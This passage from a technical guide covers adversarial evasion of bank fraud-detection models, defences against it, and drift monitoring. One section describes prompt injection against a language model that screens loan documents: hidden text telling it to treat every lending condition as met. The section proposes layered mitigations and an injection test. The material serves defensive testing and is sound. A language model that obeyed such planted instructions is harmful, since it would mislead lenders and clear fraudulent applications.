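and the score is 1 / (1 + e^−z). This model blocks payments that score above 0.50. A fraudster with a stolen card and a new device wants to spend $900, either at once or in three payments of $300. The last column shows what happens if the bank replaces the single amount with the card's total over 24 hours.

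| Invented payment | Payments in 24 hours | Score using the amount | Score using the 24-hour total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 at once | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| First $300 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Second $300 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Third $300 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.77 |

With the original feature, all three small payments pass and the bank loses $900. Using the total instead, the bank blocks the third payment and loses $600. The fraudster can then wait a day between payments or use three stolen cards, so that each payment scores 0.07 again. But waiting gives the cardholder time to notice, and extra cards cost money. The bank can also add up payments by device, which forces the fraudster to find more devices. Each of these steps reduces the fraudster's profit, though evasion remains possible.

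### What a fraudster can change

The simplest way to plan a test is to sort the model's features by how much control the attacker has over them.

| Control | Examples for a card payment | What a change requires |
|---|---|---|
| Can set | Amount, merchant, time, delivery address | A different choice at checkout |
| Can influence | Payments in 24 hours, age of the device on the account, the card's average spending | Time, extra payments or another device |
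| Can't touch | Date the account opened, past chargebacks, other customers' payments | Access to the bank's records |

A fraudster can't change some features, such as the date an account opened, but someone with 300 stolen cards can choose one from an old account. A test that holds such features fixed therefore needs to try the same fraud on several cards.

Some features also depend on others. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies and grouped the limits on an attacker into three kinds: some features must stay fixed, values must have the right type and range, and relationships between columns must hold. For instance, total debt must equal the sum of the separate debts. The attacker may not know all of these relationships, because the bank computes many features internally.

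Research on images mostly uses a simpler limit. The attacker must keep the distance between the original and altered images below a small number ε, so that a person would see the same picture. This limit fits transactions badly. Cutting a payment from $900 to $300 is a large numerical change, but the fraudster only has to make two more purchases to spend the same amount. Changing "new device" to "known device" alters one column by one unit, but may require the cardholder's phone. As Dyrmishi and colleagues point out, changing a loan applicant from employed to unemployed is also a minimal change by this measure, yet it describes a different and riskier applicant.

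A fraudster who alters a payment to evade the model has to keep it worth making. The payment doesn't have to look unchanged to a person, because nobody looks at most payments before the bank decides. If an analyst might see it later, the fraudster also has to avoid changing the fields that analysts check.

### Attacks that follow the rules of a table

The strongest published attacks on tables build these limits into the search. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, describe two of them. The first, CAPGD, uses gradients and works like this:

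1. Start from the original row, and separately from a random row nearby.
2. Change the columns in the direction that makes the model more wrong, with a penalty for every rule the row breaks.
3. Bring the row back within a distance limit.
4. Repair any column that a rule defines exactly. If the attack has changed one payment, for instance, recalculate the 24-hour total.
5. Repeat, halving the size of the changes when progress stalls.

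The quantity that step 2 tries to increase is

l(h(x), y) − Σ penalty(x, ωᵢ)

where l measures how wrong the model h is about the true label y, and each penalty is zero if the row satisfies rule ωᵢ and grows as the row moves further from satisfying it.

The second attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and then a slower genetic search, which repeatedly varies and recombines the most promising rows. The genetic search needs the model's scores but not its gradients, so it also works on boosted trees.

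Combining attacks matters because a gradient attack can fail on a vulnerable model, which a bank that runs no other test might then approve. On a dataset of network traffic with 360 rules, the gradient attack CAPGD didn't lower the detection rate of any of five neural networks. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, later ran the combined attack, CAA, on the same kinds of neural network and data. It reduced one neural network's detection rate from 96% to zero and another's from 95% to 41%.

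CAA requires hand-written rules. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) learns them from the data instead, by searching for combinations of values that almost never occur together. It then alters a row to fool the model and uses a constraint solver to move the row back to values that the rules allow. It measures effort by how many columns changed and how far, relative to each column's normal spread.

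Earlier research suggested that such rules protect a model, because attacks that obeyed them succeeded at most 60% of the time. Ben-Tov and colleagues reached 87.6% with attacks that obeyed the same older type of rule, so the earlier low rates seem to have come partly from weak attacks.

Both methods still measure effort by how many columns change and how far the values move. Ben-Tov and colleagues describe earlier work that assigned a financial cost to each change by hand, which is harder to automate but closer to what a fraudster cares about. If a bank's model has a few dozen important features, pricing changes to them by hand is probably worth the trouble.

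### Experiments on fraud

*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) is an early study of attacks on fraud detection. Its detailed results come from 1,000 German loan applications, with rejected applications standing in for fraud. The researchers trained a boosted-tree model and assumed that the attacker had the training data but could not change fields such as age and credit history. Three standard attacks got every correctly rejected application accepted, using only permitted values in the editable fields.

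At first, the same attacks failed every time because the standard software stopped as soon as the risk score fell below 0.5, while the model rejected anything above 0.192. Fraud models often have low thresholds because fraud is rare, so a tester who keeps the default setting may wrongly report that the model blocks every attack.

Cartella and colleagues also discouraged changes to fields that a human investigator would probably check. As a result, one attack changed 214 such fields across all the applications, down from 592. In one case, changing only the status of the applicant's checking account lowered the score from 0.275 to 0.127, enough for approval. But an applicant's own bank may already know that status, so this attack may not work if that bank is the lender.

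They then attacked an unnamed live system. They built a surrogate model, which imitates the target, and used it to alter 44 fraudulent transactions. The live system gave 35 of these a lower risk score than the originals and automatically accepted six, or 13.6%. With so few attempts, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 27%. This result is still more useful to a bank than the perfect score on loan data, because the altered transactions had to get past a production system.

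In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on a public set of 284,807 real card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. With full access to a logistic regression model, they shifted every feature of each detected fraud by up to 2.2 in the direction that lowered its score. The model's recall fell from 92% to 56%. They then tried 36 altered frauds on a random forest, and 34 evaded detection there too.

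These results are weak evidence of what a fraudster could do. To protect customers, the publisher of the data had replaced 28 columns with anonymous mathematical combinations of the original features, so outsiders cannot tell whether any real payment would produce the altered values. In one example, the amount, which a fraudster can set, changed only from 19.73 to 17.53.

The 56% figure is also odd, because recall stopped falling when the shift exceeded 2.2, whereas a logistic regression score should keep falling as a shift in the right direction grows. Fok and colleagues interpret this as a limit on the attack's power. More likely, the software rounded the gradient to zero for frauds that the model was almost certain about, so the attack left them unchanged. If so, the model is more vulnerable to the attack than the test suggests.

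### Loans, phishing and surrogates

*TabularBench* has no card-fraud dataset. Simonetto and colleagues accepted only public data with clearly defined features and known relationships between them, which would exclude the anonymised card payments. Of their five datasets, the one closest to a bank's work contains 1.2 million loan requests, with 28 features and nine rules.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) compares tabular foundation models with other kinds of model on those loans and two other datasets from the benchmark. The attacker had full access to the model and its example table. The next table shows the share of bad loans and phishing links that each model caught before and after CAA altered them.

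| Model | Loans, unaltered | Loans, altered | Phishing, unaltered | Phishing, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 67.9% | 10.3% | 97.4% | 16.3% |
| Random forest | 64.6% | 27.5% | 95.9% | 48.3% |
| STG (neural network) | 66.0% | 52.6% | 93.3% | 56.9% |
| TabPFN v2 | 59.7% | 9.0% | 97.1% | 25.2% |
| TabICL | 59.6% | 10.2% | 96.7% | 20.2% |

Performance on ordinary cases does not reliably predict performance under attack. XGBoost caught slightly more bad loans than STG before the attack and far fewer after it. The tabular foundation models did about as badly as XGBoost on loans, so the invented bank has no reason to trust its merchant model more or less than its card model.

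An attacker doesn't need access to the target to do this much damage. Djilani and colleagues altered loans to fool a surrogate, a neural network called VIME trained on the same data, and then gave those loans to XGBoost. XGBoost caught 10.2% of them, almost exactly the same as when they attacked it directly. But it caught 58.5% of the loans altered to fool another surrogate, STG, so the choice of surrogate made a large difference. A fraudster can try several surrogates, but each test against the real system uses up an attempt.

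Knowing the bank's data helps an attacker even more. TabPFN caught 9.2% of the altered loans when the surrogate was the same foundation model with the same example table. It caught 32.6% when the surrogate had a different sample from the same source, and 46.0% when the surrogate had only a tenth of the target's examples. Most outsiders have worse data than that. Keeping the training data and example table private therefore protects against evasion as well as poisoning and privacy attacks.

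### Comparing the attack with random changes

A model that changes its answer under attack may be so unstable that almost any input change of that size would have the same effect. To check for this, Nassiri and colleagues compared an optimised attack with random changes of the same maximum size on their two datasets of network traffic. They trained a small neural network to copy each target model's probabilities, prepared the attack on this surrogate, and tested the altered rows on the target model.

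| Target, dataset and maximum change in standard deviations | Advantage of the attack over random changes |
|---|---|
| XGBoost, first dataset, 0.30 | 38.5 points |
| TabICL, first dataset, 0.05 | 35.1 points |
| TabICL, first dataset, 0.50 | 0.6 points |
| XGBoost, second dataset, 0.50 | 38.6 points |
| TabICL, second dataset, 0.50 | 51.4 points |

With the largest changes on the first dataset, random noise fooled TabICL almost as often as the attack did, so the high success rate there reflects the model's instability rather than the attack's effectiveness. In the fourth row, the attack fooled XGBoost 64.7% of the time, compared with 26.1% for random changes. The attack did have an advantage, but reporting only the first figure would exaggerate it.

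Nassiri and colleagues let the attack change every feature and didn't check whether the resulting values could occur in real traffic. They also counted the attack as successful whenever a correct answer became wrong, even if the model was now flagging harmless traffic, which doesn't help someone trying to avoid detection. The comparison is more useful as a method than as an estimate of the risk to a bank.

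The bank should report both the attack success rate and the random success rate, not just the difference between them, because a fraudster can make random changes too. If one random variation in 20 gets through, a fraudster who tries 20 has about a 64% chance of at least one success. An unstable model also treats similar honest customers differently. If the random rate is high, the bank should consider a simpler model or smoother features.

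### A test protocol

The threat model for the invented bank already requires testers to alter known frauds and send them through a copy of the full system. Whether the result is informative depends on how the test is done.

1. Fix the attacker's budget before the test. It should cover the number of cards, devices and attempts, the time and money available, and what the attacker knows.
2. Start with recent frauds that the system caught, including several different kinds of card and merchant.
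3. Alter the raw payment rather than the finished row of features, and let the bank's own software recalculate the totals and counts. This enforces most of the relationships automatically.
4. Run three attacks with the same budget: random feasible changes, tactics suggested by fraud analysts, and an optimised attack prepared on a surrogate.
5. If the bank adds a defence, tell the testers how it works and let them design a new attack against it.
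6. Report recall and money lost for each attack.

Step 5 is easy to skip. Testers who split payments on one card would find that the 24-hour total works well, but a fraudster would find out within a day that spreading payments across three cards gets around it. Djilani and colleagues found the same problem with TabPFN. After they hardened it using CAPGD, it caught 42.0% of loans altered by CAPGD but only 14.7% of those altered by the stronger CAA.

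Suppose the invented bank tests 1,000 frauds worth $120 each.

| Invented test | Recall | Frauds that pass | Average value | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 80% | 200 | $120 | $24,000 |
| Random changes | 76% | 240 | $110 | $26,400 |
| Analysts' tactics, mainly smaller amounts | 55% | 450 | $45 | $20,250 |
| Surrogate attack | 62% | 380 | $105 | $39,900 |

The model fails the bank's test under both the analysts' tactics and the surrogate attack, because recall falls by more than the 10 points allowed. The analysts' tactics lower recall the most, but they do so by making each fraud so small that the bank loses less than it did before. The surrogate attack raises the loss by two thirds. If a gang could make three times as many small payments, the loss from the analysts' tactics would be $60,750, more than the loss from the surrogate attack, so the budget has to limit the number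 of attempts.

The bank should also subtract the attacker's costs. If preparing each payment in the surrogate attack cost a gang $150 in data and devices, the gang would lose money, and the bank could address other threats first.

### Detecting someone who is probing the model

A fraudster without a good surrogate has to learn from approvals and declines. In the simplified model, a first payment from a new device passes if it is below $820. The fraudster could find that limit by trying $900, then $700, then $800. Whether this works depends on whether the 24-hour count includes declined attempts. If it does, each try lowers the highest amount that passes by $80, so the second has to be below $740 and the third below $660. If it includes only approved payments, declined attempts don't lower the limit.

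Repeated, nearly identical attempts are a good sign that someone is probing the model. Honest customers also retry after a decline, but they often repeat the same amount or use another card. Someone probing is more likely to change one thing at a time. The bank can look for sequences on the same card or device in which one field changes steadily while most others stay fixed.

A careful gang would use each card only once, so the bank has to link cards or accounts through shared devices, delivery addresses, phone numbers or the accounts that receive the money. A single decline on a card is unremarkable, but 48 declines across 60 cards that share two devices deserve a closer look. A shared network address is weaker evidence, because thousands of honest users at a university or office may share one.

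Fraudsters who have found the threshold tend to make the largest payment that will pass, so their payments' scores may cluster just below it. The bank can detect this by comparing neighbouring bands of scores.

| Invented week | Scores 0.40–0.45 | Scores 0.45–0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3,600 | 3,000 |
| Suspicious | 3,650 | 3,900 |

At the usual ratio, the bank would expect about 3,040 payments in the upper band during the second week, so there are about 860 more than expected. The excess could come from an attack, or from the launch of a popular phone whose price produces scores in that range. Analysts should check whether the extra payments share merchants, devices or recipients before anyone lowers the threshold.

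Monitoring works less well on the scoring API. A client can train a surrogate on the scores for its ordinary payments without sending anything unusual, and requests from an attacker testing for membership look similarly ordinary. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that limiting the number of requests can restrict an attacker, but a fixed limit would also block busy clients. A better limit would be set relative to the number of payments each client completes.

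The test protocol can also measure how well the bank's monitoring detects attacks. The bank lets its testers probe the copy of the system with the monitoring switched on, and records how many attempts they make and how much money gets through before the first alert. It should also run the same monitoring on a month of ordinary traffic to count false alerts.

### What the defences cost

Adversarial training adds altered cases with their correct labels to the training data, usually generating new ones as the model learns. In *TabularBench*, its effects on the loan data ranged from excellent to disastrous.

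| Neural network | Unaltered, before → after | Altered by CAA, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% → 73.9% | 7.9% → 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% → 69.5% | 0.0% → 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% → 65.5% | 2.4% → 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% → 15.6% | 53.6% → 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% → 0.0% | 0.4% → 0.0% |

STG resisted the attack best without any defence but became almost useless with the defence. The table also leaves out false alarms. Djilani and colleagues, who reused these models, explain that their figures are recall on the class the attacker wants to escape, so a model that rejected every applicant would score 100% in both columns. On hospital data, adversarial training raised TabNet's figure for unaltered cases from 79.8% to 98.4%, which is a reason to check how many false alarms it now raises.

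For tabular foundation models, Djilani and colleagues got better results by changing the example table than by changing the weights. They replaced example rows with altered versions that kept their correct labels. The share of altered loans that TabPFN caught rose from 9.0% to 41.2%, while its precision on unaltered loans fell only from 33.9% to 33.4%. On the hospital data, the share of altered cases that TabICL caught rose from 30.5% to 54.7%, but its precision fell more, from 32.2% to 29.4%. That means about 240 false alarms for every 100 correct ones, up from 211. A bank that uses this method has to record the altered rows in its ledger, or someone may later mistake them for poisoning.

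None of these results covers adversarial training of boosted trees. The bank can still add altered fraud examples to its card data and retrain, but it should measure false alarms among honest customers who behave similarly, such as people who buy furniture in three instalments on a new phone.

Cross-checked features are often cheaper. They combine information from several sources, so the fraudster has to change all of them consistently. Examples include the 24-hour total and a comparison of the delivery address with the card issuer's records. Suppose that each month the new totals catch 500 more frauds at the invented bank, saving $60,000, and flag 9,000 more honest payments. If each false alarm costs $4 in staff time and lost business, the bank gains $24,000 a month. If each costs more than $6.67, the bank loses money.

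A related defence rejects rows that break known rules; the system Simonetto and colleagues describe quarantines them. This defence can stop a crude attack through an API or a loan application form, where an outsider supplies several related fields. It does little against card fraud, because the bank calculates the totals itself, so they are always consistent.

Giving the attacker less information, or giving it later, slows probing. The bank has only a quarter of a second to answer a card payment, but it can delay what the fraudster gains, for instance by holding a new merchant's payout for a few days. It can also give the same message for every decline. Suppose this leads to 2,000 more calls a month from honest customers who don't know what went wrong, at $6 each. That costs $12,000 a month, the same as one percentage point of recall, so the single message makes sense only if it prevents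 at least that much fraud.

As with membership inference, an attacker who sees only decisions can still succeed with more attempts, so coarser answers work best alongside monitoring.

### Instructions hidden in submitted documents

A language model that checks documents is vulnerable to prompt injection. The model receives the bank's instructions and the applicant's document as one sequence of text, and it cannot reliably separate the bank's instructions from the applicant's text. An applicant can therefore include a sentence telling the model to treat every lending condition as met.

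The sentence can be invisible to a loan officer. It might be white text on a white page, tiny print in a footer, a comment in the file or text inside an image. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's weights or plant a backdoor. The same wording may work on several banks' models, and sending an application costs little.

Defences often appear stronger in their designers' tests than they are. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. In the original tests, attackers had very low success rates against most of these defences. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of them in the large majority of attempts. The study didn't cover loan checking, but the result is a good reason not to rely on a filter or a carefully worded warning to the model.

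It is safer to limit what a successful instruction can achieve. The invented bank could divide the work as follows:

1. Convert each page to an image and read the text from that, so that invisible text drops out. Compare this with the text stored in the file, and send the application to a person if they differ substantially.
2. Have one model extract only specific facts, such as revenue and existing debt, in a fixed format. It should have no access to other customers' files and no power to send messages or approve loans.
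3. Check the main figures against filed accounts or the bank's own records.
4. Use ordinary code to calculate ratios and apply the numerical parts of the lending policy.
5. Show the loan officer the passage behind each extracted fact, and leave the approval to the officer.

Each measure has limits. Reading from images removes white text, but not small print or instructions inside a picture. A hidden instruction can't make the extraction model approve a loan, but it might make the model report revenue of $5 million instead of $500,000, which is why the third measure matters. Some parts of a lending policy require judgment and won't fit into a fixed format, so for those a model may still have to read the applicant's own words.

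To test the system, the bank can take 200 past applications that the system should refer to an officer and make two altered copies of each. One copy contains a hidden instruction to approve, and the other has harmless text of the same length in the same place. Suppose the system wrongly clears 31 copies with the instruction and four with the harmless text. The four errors show that the model is somewhat unstable, and the difference of 27 is the best estimate of how many additional errors the instruction caused. Testers should then study the defences and write new instructions to get around them, including some in other languages and some split between two documents.

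## Detecting drift after deployment

A fraud model can get worse after release even if nobody attacks it, because the payments it scores keep changing. The NSA and its partner agencies call this decline natural and expected, and warn that it usually starts small. A bank may struggle to notice it, because labels arrive late and, for blocked payments, often never arrive.

### Three kinds of drift

X is a payment's features and Y is whether it is actually fraudulent. P(X) is how common each kind of payment is, P(Y) is the base rate of fraud, and P(Y given X) is the chance that a payment with particular features is fraudulent.

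| Kind of drift | What changes | Example | Visible without labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate drift | P(X) | A sale brings many more large electronics purchases, no riskier than before | Yes |
| Label shift | P(Y) | A data breach doubles the number of stolen cards in use, and thieves use them as before | Partly |
| Concept drift | P(Y given X) | Small purchases from a customer's own phone stop being safe because thieves learn to take over phones | Not if P(X) stays the same |

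The last column follows Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*.

The three kinds of drift overlap. Suppose one pattern is 100 times as common among frauds as among honest payments. If the share of all payments that are fraudulent rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, the share among payments with that pattern rises from 9.1% to 16.7%. Label shift therefore changes P(Y given X) too, but the bank can correct for it by rescaling the scores, without learning new patterns.

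Drift can also start in the bank's own systems. The agencies give the example of a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres. A model that uses the distance between two purchases would then receive numbers 1.6 times as large and might flag many honest travellers.

### Why tests before release miss it

Many teams test a model on a random share of the data they collected for training. If a bank shuffles a year of payments and holds back a fifth for testing, the training set contains frauds from the same weeks as the test set. The test then measures how well the model handles the past year rather than next month. Training on the older months and testing on the newer ones is more realistic, but the test must still stop at the last month with complete labels.

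No test set, including the trusted holdout, contains a fraud method that nobody has used yet. The test data also lacks reliable labels for payments that the previous model blocked.

*Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) was an early attempt to build label delay into the design of a fraud model. It describes a bank whose investigators check the riskiest payments each day and report back at once. The bank labels the rest only after a fixed number of days, when it assumes that any undisputed payment was genuine. The investigators' labels are current but cover only payments the model already rated as risky. By the time the bank has labels for every payment, those labels may be out of date.

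Training one classifier on each group of labels and averaging the two scores gave more precise alerts than pooling all the labels. The few fresh labels have little influence in a pooled training set.

In a follow-up study, *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues used more than 75 million online card payments. A model trained on the latest week of payments, with every label available immediately, beat one trained on eight days of payments from a week earlier. No bank could train the first model in practice, but the comparison shows that even a week's delay worsens performance.

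How much harm a label delay does depends on how fast fraud changes. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides the label delay by the time a new pattern takes to replace an old one. It treats a ratio of 0.25 as safe and 2 as unsafe, because at 2 the labels describe a pattern that has already gone. If labels take two months to arrive and a gang changes its method over one month, the ratio is 2.

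Dal Pozzolo and colleagues mostly assumed in their experiments that fraud labels arrive after a week. Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), who work at Mastercard, say that labels often arrive one to six months after the model's prediction. Part of the delay comes from customers, who must notice the fraud and then dispute it with their bank (*Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information*, 2018).

### How fast fraud models decay

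To measure the effect of an abrupt change, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues joined pairs of non-consecutive months and ran their models across the join. From the first month to the second, the share of alerted cards that were fraudulent fell by 12.5% in relative terms for a model trained only on delayed labels, and by 7.7% for the method that also used investigators' fresh labels. These figures depend partly on how much fraud each month contained, because alerts are more precise when there is more fraud to find.

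In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) evaluated an isolation forest, an outlier detector that uses no labels, on a public set of about 590,000 payments. Ozechi trained the detector on the earliest 60% of the payments and tested it on four later periods. Its PR-AUC, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, fell by 46% from the first test period to the last.

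The model lost nearly half its PR-AUC, but ageing doesn't seem to be the main cause. Ozechi also trained a new isolation forest on each later period, and all the models lost between 45% and 49%, including the one trained on the last period. Retraining raised PR-AUC by at most 8.8%. The fraud rate dropped from 4.32% to 3.75%, which lowers PR-AUC, but not by nearly half. Most likely, the later frauds looked less unusual, and retraining can't do much about that if the model only flags unusual payments.

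A random forest trained on fraud labels showed no statistically significant drop in performance on the same data. One model's rate of decay is therefore a poor guide to another's, so a bank has to measure how quickly its own models decay.

### What the delay costs

Suppose recall at the invented bank falls overnight from 80% to 60%, and labels take two months to arrive. The bank then misses 4,000 frauds a month instead of 2,000. Before the fall becomes visible, it misses 4,000 more frauds than usual and loses an extra $480,000.

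Losses continue during retraining because, as *When to Retrain* (2026) points out, the old model keeps making decisions while the new one is being prepared. At the invented bank, each further day costs $8,000, so three weeks of retraining and approval would add $168,000. Solozobov notes that quality checks and manual validation add delay at regulated firms, and that confirming a suspected problem can take six months or longer.

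### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) requires no labels. It compares the share of payments in each band of a feature or score with the share in an earlier period. If pᵢ is the old share in band i and qᵢ the new one,

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

| Invented payments | Old share | New share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
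| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Large | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

A common rule of thumb is that a PSI above 0.2 signals a significant shift (Solozobov, 2026, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*). This change would not raise an alarm under that rule, even though large payments are now 50% more common.

The index has a much worse blind spot for rare events. Suppose a score has two bands with half of all payments in each. Fraud makes up 0.1% of payments, and all of it moves from the upper band to the lower one. The shares change from 50% and 50% to 49.9% and 50.1%, so

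PSI = −0.001 × ln(0.998) + 0.001 × ln(1.002) ≈ 0.000004

This is one fifty-thousandth of the usual alarm level, even though every fraud has moved to the band that the bank considers safer. Narrower bands don't help much. If 2,000 frauds a month slip below the hypothetical bank's threshold, monthly flags fall from 50,000 to 48,000, a 4% drop that could easily be ordinary variation between months.

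PSI is still useful for finding broken inputs, such as a feature that is suddenly missing or in the wrong units, because these faults affect many payments at once.

### When a significant change doesn't matter

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples of one feature. For every value, it calculates the share of each sample at or below that value. The test statistic is the largest gap between these two shares. For two samples of n payments each, this gap is statistically significant at the 1% level if it exceeds about 1.63 × √(2/n).

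| Payments in each sample | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.3 percentage points |
| 100,000 | 0.73 points |
| 10,000,000 | 0.07 points |

With 10 million payments a month, the test could detect fraud moving between bands, which creates a gap of 0.1 points. But a public holiday or a rise in petrol prices can easily create a larger gap. The bank would get alarms every month and could not tell which ones concerned fraud. A low p-value means that chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but the difference may not cost the bank any money.

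In Ozechi's data, the test found significant changes in 54% to 70% of the 376 features in every period, while the random forest continued to perform well. Solozobov cites a clearer case from supply-chain models, in which Eck and colleagues found that every KS test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice.

Some designs still use statistical significance to trigger alerts. *ChequeMark* (2026), a proposal for detecting fraud in business deposits, suggests a retraining alert when a KS test on a key feature gives a p-value below 0.01. That might work for a bank with a few thousand deposits, but at the invented bank's scale the alert would probably fire constantly.

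A harmless change can also be large. The fraud-detection vendor SentiLink describes one in *Something went bump in the data*. After a partner changed its application form, an email field that had been mostly empty was almost always filled in. The model's scores became less confident, but the amount of fraud it caught and its false-positive rate were still acceptable. SentiLink kept the model and reset the baseline for its drift checks.

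### American Express's test without labels

A KS test on each column separately misses changes in how columns relate. New devices and large amounts might each stay as common as before but start to occur together, which is the kind of change that fraud can cause. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, developed a method at American Express that compares all the columns at once:

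1. Take three sets of payments: the training data, a reference set from the same period, and new payments.
2. Split each set into batches, for instance 100 batches of 100 rows.
3. Measure the distance from each training batch to a reference batch, and from the same training batch to a batch of new payments.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the two distances differ on average.

If payments haven't changed, both distances should be about the same. Comparing every row in one set of 10,000 with every row in another takes about 100 million comparisons. Splitting each set into 100 batches of 100 rows and comparing the batches in pairs reduces that to 1 million.

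They tried three distance measures on artificial data with 100 columns and compared them with Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) tests corrected for the number of columns. Each table cell gives a method's power, meaning the share of real changes it detected, for the smallest and largest changes tested.

| Method | Averages shift | Spread changes | Columns become correlated | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
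| Batches, maximum mean discrepancy | 4% → 99% | 3% → 92% | 37% → 97% | 3% |
| Batches, Kullback–Leibler divergence | 6% → 9% | 31% → 100% | 95% → 100% | 6% |
| Batches, earth mover's distance | 4% → 11% | 30% → 100% | 7% → 9% | 4% |
| KS test on each column | 100% → 100% | 2% → 100% | 9% → 1% | 5% |

All four methods came close to the 5% target for false alarms. No single method detects every kind of change, so a bank using this approach would need at least two. The KS test detected every shift in averages partly because it had larger samples. It was fast enough to process 87,900 rows in the time allowed, compared with 5,000 or 10,000 for the batched methods. In a later experiment with 5,000 rows, it detected the smallest shift in averages only 9% of the time.

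Tan, Shih and colleagues also trained classifiers to combine the results of the four methods. The best classifier was right 71.4% of the time, but it gave false alarms in 9% of cases without drift, and its training examples contained the same kinds of drift as the test examples.

The data all came from normal distributions rather than American Express payments, and each change affected every column of every new row. A new type of fraud affects perhaps one row in several thousand, so the reported power is a poor guide to how soon the detection method would catch it.

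Tan, Shih and colleagues also state that no method of this kind can detect a change in P(Y given X) alone. Solozobov confirmed this on 1.37 million loans by changing some of the labels and leaving the features untouched. The label-free measures inevitably stayed the same, since only the labels had changed. When real fraudsters change their methods, they usually leave some trace in the features, but honest payments can easily hide it.

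### Estimating performance from the scores

Another approach estimates precision and recall directly from the model's scores. If the scores are calibrated, 16% of the payments that score 0.16 are fraudulent. The bank can then add up the scores of all flagged payments to estimate how many frauds it caught, and add up the rest to estimate how many it missed:

estimated recall = sum of scores of flagged payments / sum of all scores

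At the invented bank, the sums are normally 8,000 and 2,000, which gives the correct recall of 80%. If 2,000 frauds start to look like honest payments and drop below the threshold, the 48,000 remaining flags still have an average score of 16%, so the bank estimates that they include 7,680 frauds. It still estimates about 2,000 missed frauds, so it puts recall at 79% when the true figure is 60%.

The method fails under concept drift because the scores are no longer calibrated. Solozobov warns that the estimates then typically overstate performance, when the bank most needs accurate estimates. They work better under covariate drift, where the mix of payments changes but the risk of each kind does not.

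In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) present a newer method designed specifically for covariate drift. They argue that detecting drift in the data doesn't adequately measure its effect on performance, which fits the KS results. Three of them listed the monitoring company NannyML as their employer in a 2024 preprint, so they had a commercial interest in the subject.

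Other methods train additional models and measure how often they disagree. If models that agreed on last year's payments give different answers this month, at least some of them must be wrong. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, report that one such method raises few false alarms when the data changes harmlessly. But models trained on the same past frauds may all miss a new type and so agree on the wrong answer.

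PRODEM, Sethi and colleagues' system at Mastercard, uses a second model to detect when the fraud model is getting worse (*Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*). According to Solozobov, PRODEM works month by month, which is too coarse for decisions a bank has to make daily or weekly.

Before relying on any of these methods, a bank can test it on past months that now have complete labels. The bank runs the method using only the data available at the time and compares each estimate with the recall it later measured. The most important months to test are those in which fraudsters changed tactics.

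### Detectors that use errors

Detecting drift is much easier once labels arrive. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a list of the model's recent results, with 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. As new results come in, it tries splitting the list into an older and a newer part and compares their error rates. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, it reports drift and discards the older part. The list grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change, so the bank doesn't have to choose how long the list should be.

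The bank has to choose which errors to count. Its overall error rate is normally 0.44%, mostly from false alarms, and a fall in recall from 80% to 60% would raise it only to 0.46%. The detector works better if the bank gives it only confirmed frauds and records whether the model missed each one. The same fall in recall would raise this miss rate from 20% to 40%. The bank normally misses 67 of its roughly 333 frauds a day, give or take about seven. After the fall it would miss 133, so one day's labels would be enough to reveal the problem.

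But that day's labels take two months to arrive. For this reason, Solozobov considers ADWIN and similar detectors inapplicable to fraud in their original form. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows the effect of delayed labels with simulated mental-health data. Precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no label-free monitor signalled the drop reliably. A detector that used labels never fired when they came a month late, but the simulation covered only about 34 days, so the detector had almost no time left after the first labels arrived.

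### Blocked payments and the control group

Confirmed frauds are also an incomplete record, because blocked payments can't lead to chargebacks. A lack of complaints doesn't prove that a blocked payment was fraudulent either, since many honest customers just use another card.

Investigators see only the payments that the model selects for them, so their decisions don't represent all payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried a standard correction, which gives a training example less weight the more likely it was to be selected, but it didn't help. The riskiest payments are the most likely to be selected, so the correction gave the least weight to the examples that most resemble fraud. The correction did work when they replaced the investigators' cases with a random selection of payments above €500.

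To create a control group, the bank deliberately releases a random sample of the payments its model flags. If the invented bank releases 1% of its 50,000 monthly flags, it lets 500 payments through, of which about 80 are fraudulent. At $120 each, the fraudulent payments cost $9,600 a month, little more than one day's loss from the fall in recall described earlier. The other 420 are honest purchases that the bank would otherwise have stopped.

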